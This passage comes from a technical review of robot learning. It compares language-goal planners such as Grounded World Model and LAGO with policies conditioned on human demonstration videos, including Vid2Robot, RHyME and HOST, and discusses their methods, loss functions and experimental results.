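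*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng et al., 2026) starts with an existing network that gives videos and matching descriptions similar embeddings. Training for this match favors embeddings that ignore the body and camera, since the same description can fit videos of many people from many angles. Li and colleagues keep this network unchanged and train only a predictor. For each candidate movement, they draw the robot's future poses on a black background, and the predictor estimates the embedding of the video that would follow. The planner picks the candidate whose predicted embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the instruction's embedding.

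In one simulated test, the planner had to identify cubes and destinations from unfamiliar pictures and descriptions. It completed 87% of 288 tasks, while ten policies trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22% and the best reached 47%. The planner had an advantage because it only had to choose among 12 recorded motions. But the policies were also trained on these motions, and they mostly failed by choosing the wrong cube or destination. The planner still succeeded 83% of the time when an xArm6 replaced the Panda arm used in the training data.

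A more direct comparison with goal images used 14 picking and placing tasks in a realistic simulator. Both systems scored the same candidate movements.

| System and goal | Successes out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Grounded World Model, words | 70 |
| Grounded World Model, words, opposite camera | 65 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, goal image | 25 |

V-JEPA 2-AC chose the wrong object or destination in all 45 of its failures. The systems use different encoders, so the improvement can't be attributed to the words alone. From the opposite camera, all five failures involved one small object in shadow. On a real Franka arm, the system succeeded in 55 of 60 trials, compared with 52 for a system that uses a large vision-language model to interpret the instruction.

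In these picking tasks, the words determined which object to take, but a separate network chose the grasp. In a pushing test, the words had to guide the contact as well. The robot was asked to push a cube of a named colour. It moved the correct cube at least 3 cm in 153 of 300 trials and never moved another cube. The instruction was enough to identify the target, but the search often failed to find effective contact.

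*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead turns a sentence into goal embeddings that a latent planner can use. Its system, LAGO, uses the same network to predict the next embedding from an action and to predict goals from an instruction. To predict a goal, the network also takes a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and predicts how the current scene will look when that fraction of the remaining task is done. The predicted goals are based on the robot's current image, so they match its body and viewpoint.

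At each step, LAGO predicts five intermediate goals $g_1, \ldots, g_5$ and scores a ten-step plan by

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \lambda^k \left(-\tau \log \sum_{h=1}^{10} e^{-d(\hat{z}_h, g_k)/\tau}\right)$$

where $d$ is the mean squared error between the predicted embedding $\hat{z}_h$ and the goal, and $\lambda$ can give earlier goals more weight. With a small $\tau$, the bracket is roughly the plan's smallest distance to that goal. If a plan has distances of 9, 1 and 4, it scores about 1. The robot can therefore pass an intermediate goal and keep going, which allows detours. On Kingdom, a grid world with water to avoid, success fell from 80% to 0% when Barbeau and colleagues raised $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.3.

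With the goal ten steps away on Kingdom, LAGO succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 30% for a policy that copied the same demonstrations. But at the two longest distances in a simulated cube task, LAGO succeeded in 29% and 11% of trials, while the copying policy succeeded in 45% and 40%. Replacing LAGO's intermediate goals with perfect ones made no difference on the cube task, so the translation from words was probably not the cause. Barbeau and colleagues suspect that the network predicts grasping badly.

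LAGO learned from 10,000 demonstrations with written instructions, some of which gave exact coordinates, though a person would rarely instruct a robot that way. A goal image fixes where the cup sits on the plate and which way its handle points, while the instruction "on the plate" leaves both open.

### A towel folded by two hands

Suppose a user folds a towel in half and takes a photo from across the table, showing both hands holding the edges together. The robot has one arm with a two-finger gripper, and its camera is fixed on the opposite side of the table.

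To edit the picture, a program has to remove both hands and generate the cloth hidden under them, including the corners. It also has to choose where to draw the robot's single gripper. If it draws the gripper at one corner, nothing holds the other corner down, and a springy towel may not stay down by itself. If it draws no gripper, the planner may move the arm away instead of folding the towel. The edited picture keeps the position and direction of the fold, but it also keeps the photographer's viewpoint unless the program edits the robot's live image instead.

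A goal given as object positions leaves out the hands and, once someone has located the phone, the viewpoint. But a towel has no single pose. If a user folds a 60 by 40 cm towel to 30 by 40 cm, the goal could require the four corners to meet in two pairs, but a towel with a crumpled middle can also meet that requirement. Specifying more points on the towel would rule this out, but the upper layer hides the lower one, so someone has to assume where the hidden points are.

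"Fold the towel in half" leaves out the hands, the viewpoint and the hidden layer. Grounded World Model would still need another program to propose a folding motion that one gripper can perform, and LAGO would need demonstrations of folding paired with written instructions. The sentence also doesn't specify whether the folded towel should measure 30 by 40 cm or 60 by 20 cm. It even allows a fold that leaves the edges 3 cm apart, although the photograph shows them meeting.

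## Policies that take a human demonstration as their instruction

A folded towel is hard to describe with a goal image, a list of positions or a sentence, but anyone can film themselves folding one. A policy can take that video as input without computing a distance between it and the robot's own observations. To train the policy, researchers collect paired demonstrations of a person and a robot doing the same task, and the policy learns to output the robot's actions when given the person's video. At run time, the policy receives one demonstration from a person, and the robot then acts.

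Let $V$ be the demonstration, $S$ the robot's recent images and $a$ an action. Training makes the recorded actions $a_i$ as probable as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid S_i, V_i)$$

An ideal network trained this way reproduces the frequencies in its data. Suppose 100 training videos show a hand resting on the lid of a jar, each paired with a robot demonstration. In 80 of the demonstrations the robot closed the jar and withdrew, and in the other 20 it kept pressing. Given a similar video, the policy assigns 80% probability to withdrawing, so a robot that always takes the most likely action will withdraw.

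All of those videos show a human hand, but the training objective doesn't reward the robot for resembling it. The hand is only part of the input, so the policy doesn't face the planner's trade-off between matching the body and moving the object. The people who pair the human videos with robot demonstrations decide what counts as doing the same thing. If they pair a hand on a lid with a robot that withdraws, they have defined the task by its effect on the object rather than by the position of the hand.

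The policy also has no residual. It outputs a most likely action for any video, even an unrelated one, such as a video of somebody playing the piano. Nearly equal action probabilities might be a warning, but a network can also assign a high probability to a wrong action when the input is unlike its training data.

### How Vid2Robot reads a demonstration

Jain, Attarian and colleagues (2024), in *Vid2Robot*, trained such a policy for a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper. They used about 100,000 robot videos and 10,000 human ones, and paired videos that had the same written instruction, such as "open top drawer". In more than 90% of the data, both videos in a pair showed a robot. For most of the rest, people acted out instructions from the existing robot recordings and filmed from the robot's point of view, so the camera position varies less than it would in videos from phone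 users. In a small fraction of the data, a person and a robot did the task in the same place.

The video reaches the robot's actions in five steps.

1. The system takes 16 frames of the demonstration, always including the first and last, and the robot's own latest eight frames.
2. One image network turns every frame into 196 patch embeddings.
3. A second network compresses the demonstration into 64 vectors, and another compresses the robot's frames into 64 more.
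4. For each robot vector, the system calculates how relevant each demonstration vector is and mixes in their contents accordingly. This is called cross-attention. Like the Minecraft agent, the policy can therefore relate things at different positions in the two images.
5. A decoder outputs 11 numbers for each of the next four time steps. They cover the arm, the gripper, the wheels and a mode, which can end the attempt.

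The policy therefore learns when to stop from its examples and needs no distance threshold.

Jain and colleagues added three losses to the one for actions because they considered their data too few for a network of this size. One is temporal cycle-consistency, which XIRL also uses, applied to the frames of each pair. Another compares whole videos. If $z_i$ is the embedding of demonstration $i$ and $z'_j$ that of robot video $j$, the loss is

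$$-\sum_{i,j} \log \sigma\big(y_{ij}(\tau\, z_i \cdot z'_j + b)\big)$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the network learns $\tau$ and $b$. It pulls paired videos together and pushes all others apart. The last loss does the same with videos and their written instructions. With all four losses the policy succeeded in 61% of trials, compared with 45% when it learned from actions alone. The loss for written instructions contributed only one or two points of this.

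### Human and robot demonstrators compared

Jain and colleagues tested nine tasks from the training set with new videos, running eight trials per task. BC-Z, an earlier video-conditioned policy, learned from the same data.

| Policy | Robot demonstrates | Human demonstrates |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Z | 52.6% | 30.6% |
| Vid2Robot | 54.9% | 52.8% |

BC-Z's success rate fell 22 points when a person replaced the robot in the video, so training on human–robot pairs doesn't by itself remove the effect of the different body. Vid2Robot's fell only two points, but with about 72 trials per figure, the true loss could be 15 points. The effect also varied by task. With a human demonstration instead of a robot one, Vid2Robot's success rate fell from 92% to 63% for opening drawers but rose from 75% to 100% for picking up objects.

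All these tasks were familiar, so it is unclear how much the robot needed the video. When Jain and colleagues replaced the video with blank frames, Vid2Robot still succeeded in 23% of trials on three tasks. The scene alone can indicate the task, as when a closed drawer is the only object within reach.

In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this more strictly by showing simulated robots a video of the wrong task. They counted a trial as a success if the robot completed the task from the correct video.

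| Policy | Correct video | Similar task | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 81% | 31% | 30% |
| Diffusion Policy | 67% | 3% | 0% |

ACT scored highest of all the policies when given the correct video, but it could often infer the task from the scene alone. Diffusion Policy depended almost completely on the video. The scores with the correct video are therefore not enough to tell which policy was following the demonstration.

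### When the person does the job differently

The human videos for Vid2Robot showed people doing roughly what the robot did. In *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution*, Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied how closely the demonstrator's method matched the robot's. In a simulated kitchen, they replaced the demonstrating robot with a sphere that moved where its gripper would have been. In the easy set, only the appearance differed. In the medium set, the demonstrator also used another technique, for example lifting an object that the robot would drag. In the hard set, the demonstrator did two tasks at once, as a person with two hands might.

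The RHyME paper compares its method with XSkill, which groups human and robot images by visual similarity. XSkill trains its policy only on robot videos and then gives it human ones, relying on the two having similar embeddings. RHyME did better on all three sets. The gap was largest on the hard one, where the robot completed 53% of the demonstrated tasks with RHyME and 1% with XSkill. As the human and robot ways of doing the tasks diverged, their embeddings also grouped less clearly by task, so XSkill was giving its policy inputs unlike any it had trained on.

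Before training the policy, RHyME cuts each long robot video into short clips and, for each one, finds the most similar clip in a collection of demonstrator videos, so nobody has to pair the videos by hand. It then joins the retrieved clips into an imagined demonstration. The policy learns the same robot actions from both the robot video and the imagined one.

To compare clips, RHyME uses optimal transport, which measures how cheaply one set of frames can be matched to another:

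$$d = \min_M \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} M_{ij}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between robot frame $i$ and demonstrator frame $j$, and $M_{ij}$ is the share of the matching assigned to that pair. Within each clip, every frame's shares must add up to the same total.

Suppose the robot moves a kettle and then switches on a light, with embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A clip of a demonstrator doing both at once might have the embedding $(0.71, 0.71)$ in every frame. Its cosine distance from either robot frame is 0.29, so $d = 0.29$. A clip that shows only the kettle matches one robot frame perfectly and the other not at all, which gives $d = 0.5$. RHyME therefore retrieves the clip with both tasks. Cycle-consistency can fail here because a cycle that starts at the kettle passes through a frame showing both tasks and may return to the light. Kedia and colleagues tried cycle-consistency as an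 alternative and got worse results on every set.

The experiments on a real Franka arm used 40 robot recordings and about 15 minutes of human video. Given human videos that combined familiar tasks in new ways, the robot completed 67% of the tasks with RHyME and 33% with XSkill. Most of this gain seems to come from the light switch task, which XSkill never attempted and RHyME completed nine times out of ten. If each of the ten test videos showed three tasks, as the training recordings did, RHyME completed about ten more tasks than XSkill, and the light switch accounts for nine of them. The robot already had to know every task and the transitions between them, so the video only specified which tasks to do and in what order.

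Zhou and colleagues kept the two bodies about the same and changed the scene at four levels: the robot had the same objects as the person, the same objects in other places, different objects of the same kind, or an object that works differently, such as matcha powder in place of a tea bag. They fine-tuned four policies on ten robot demonstrations per task. On real robots, average success at the four levels was 42%, 42%, 39% and 29%. XSkill fell furthest between the third and fourth levels, from 56% to 29%, while ACT stayed at 33%.

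Without fine-tuning, success on new tasks was much lower, but it did not fall at the last level. In simulation, no policy averaged above 13%. On real robots, XSkill's success rate rose from 24% to 33% as the number of training tasks increased from 15 to 45, while π0.5, which received a written description of the video, stayed at about 4%.

### Predicting the robot's own images first

A more recent system, *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does much better on new tasks by adding a prediction step between watching the demonstration and acting. Its network estimates how far the robot has got in the demonstrated task, predicts what the robot's own cameras will see next, and derives the actions from that prediction. The predicted images show grippers instead of hands, so they resemble the rewritten goals of the previous section, but the network produces new ones as the task goes on.

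Chen and colleagues also changed what the network learns to predict. Other policies learn the robot's actions a fixed number of steps ahead, even though people and robots work at different speeds. Chen and colleagues first align each pair of videos by progress through the task. If a stretch of the human video covers the task from 40% to 50%, the network learns to predict what the robot does over the same tenth of the task, however long the robot takes.

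Given one human video per task, the system succeeded in 62% of trials with two ARX arms on tasks absent from its training data. The better of two earlier methods, rebuilt on the same network, succeeded in 19%.

| Version | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Whole video as input, fixed number of steps ahead | 21% |
| Only the stretch with matching clock time | 29% |
| Only the stretch with matching progress | 45% |
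| Also predicts the robot over the same progress (full system) | 62% |
| Full system, but actions directly from the video | 34% |

The last row suggests that translating the demonstration into the robot's own images accounts for much of the success, although that version also lacks the progress estimate. Adding the estimate alone raised success from 34% to 43%. Chen and colleagues tested only this pair of arms and ran the comparisons with earlier methods themselves.

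### Does large, varied training align the two bodies?

Vid2Robot, RHyME and HOST all include a procedure for matching human and robot videos. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence (2025) asked whether enough varied robot data makes such procedures unnecessary. They fine-tuned π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions, on equal parts robot and human data. They treated people as one more kind of robot and added no loss term to align the human and robot data.

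The 14 hours of human video each introduced something missing from the robot data for that task.

| Task | New in the human video | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg figures are sorting accuracy, so 57% is little better than chance.

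Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with versions of π0.5 trained on less varied robot data. Human video didn't help the versions trained with none or a quarter of the varied data. It clearly helped those trained with three quarters or more, and it helped most when the earlier training also included other kinds of robot. More varied robot data alone did not teach the policy to sort eggs, but it allowed the policy to learn sorting from human video.

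To see why, they compared the network's embeddings of human and robot data using t-SNE, which plots each embedding as a point in two dimensions and is designed to keep near neighbours together. Without the earlier robot training, human and robot points formed separate groups. The groups overlapped more as that training became more varied. The plots are consistent with the network having learned to represent both bodies alike, but t-SNE can distort the distances between groups. Each point was also an average of 200 output vectors, and two averages can be close even when the individual vectors differ. A planner that compares images patch by patch needs the individual vectors to match.

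The team also did not rely on scale alone to match human data to robot data. People wore cameras on their heads and, in most tests, on their wrists, to mimic the robot's cameras. They repeated each task in the style of robot recordings. The researchers converted hand positions into gripper movements, but took the opening and closing of the gripper from robot data alone. Human data was nearly as useful as recordings from the target robot for the egg and dresser tasks, but clearly less useful for clearing the table.

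This study used human video only for training. At run time, the robot received a written instruction and its own camera images, which showed no people. A policy can learn from human video that brown eggs go in the right-hand carton without being able to infer from a new video what the person who made it wants.

*Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of human video as the goal. It adapts π0.5 to take a human video as input. On ten simulated tasks, the adapted model succeeded about 50% of the time on average, compared with 6% for Vid2Robot trained on the same benchmark. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to π0.5's large-scale pretraining, but the two systems also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Given a written description of the video instead, π0.5 succeeded about 19% of the time. On tasks with several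 stages, π0.5 never exceeded 25%. When the test scenes contained clutter absent from training, the better of its two versions fell to about 31% overall.

In HOST, Chen and colleagues varied the amount of earlier training while keeping human video as the goal. Their network first learned to follow one robot recording while reproducing another, using 193,462 recordings of 229 tasks. It then trained on 5,847 human videos paired with robot ones. When trained only on these pairs, it performed poorly on new tasks, and success rose steadily with the amount of robot data. This agrees with Physical Intelligence's finding that robot data makes human video more useful, but HOST still relied on human–robot pairs and on aligning them by progress.
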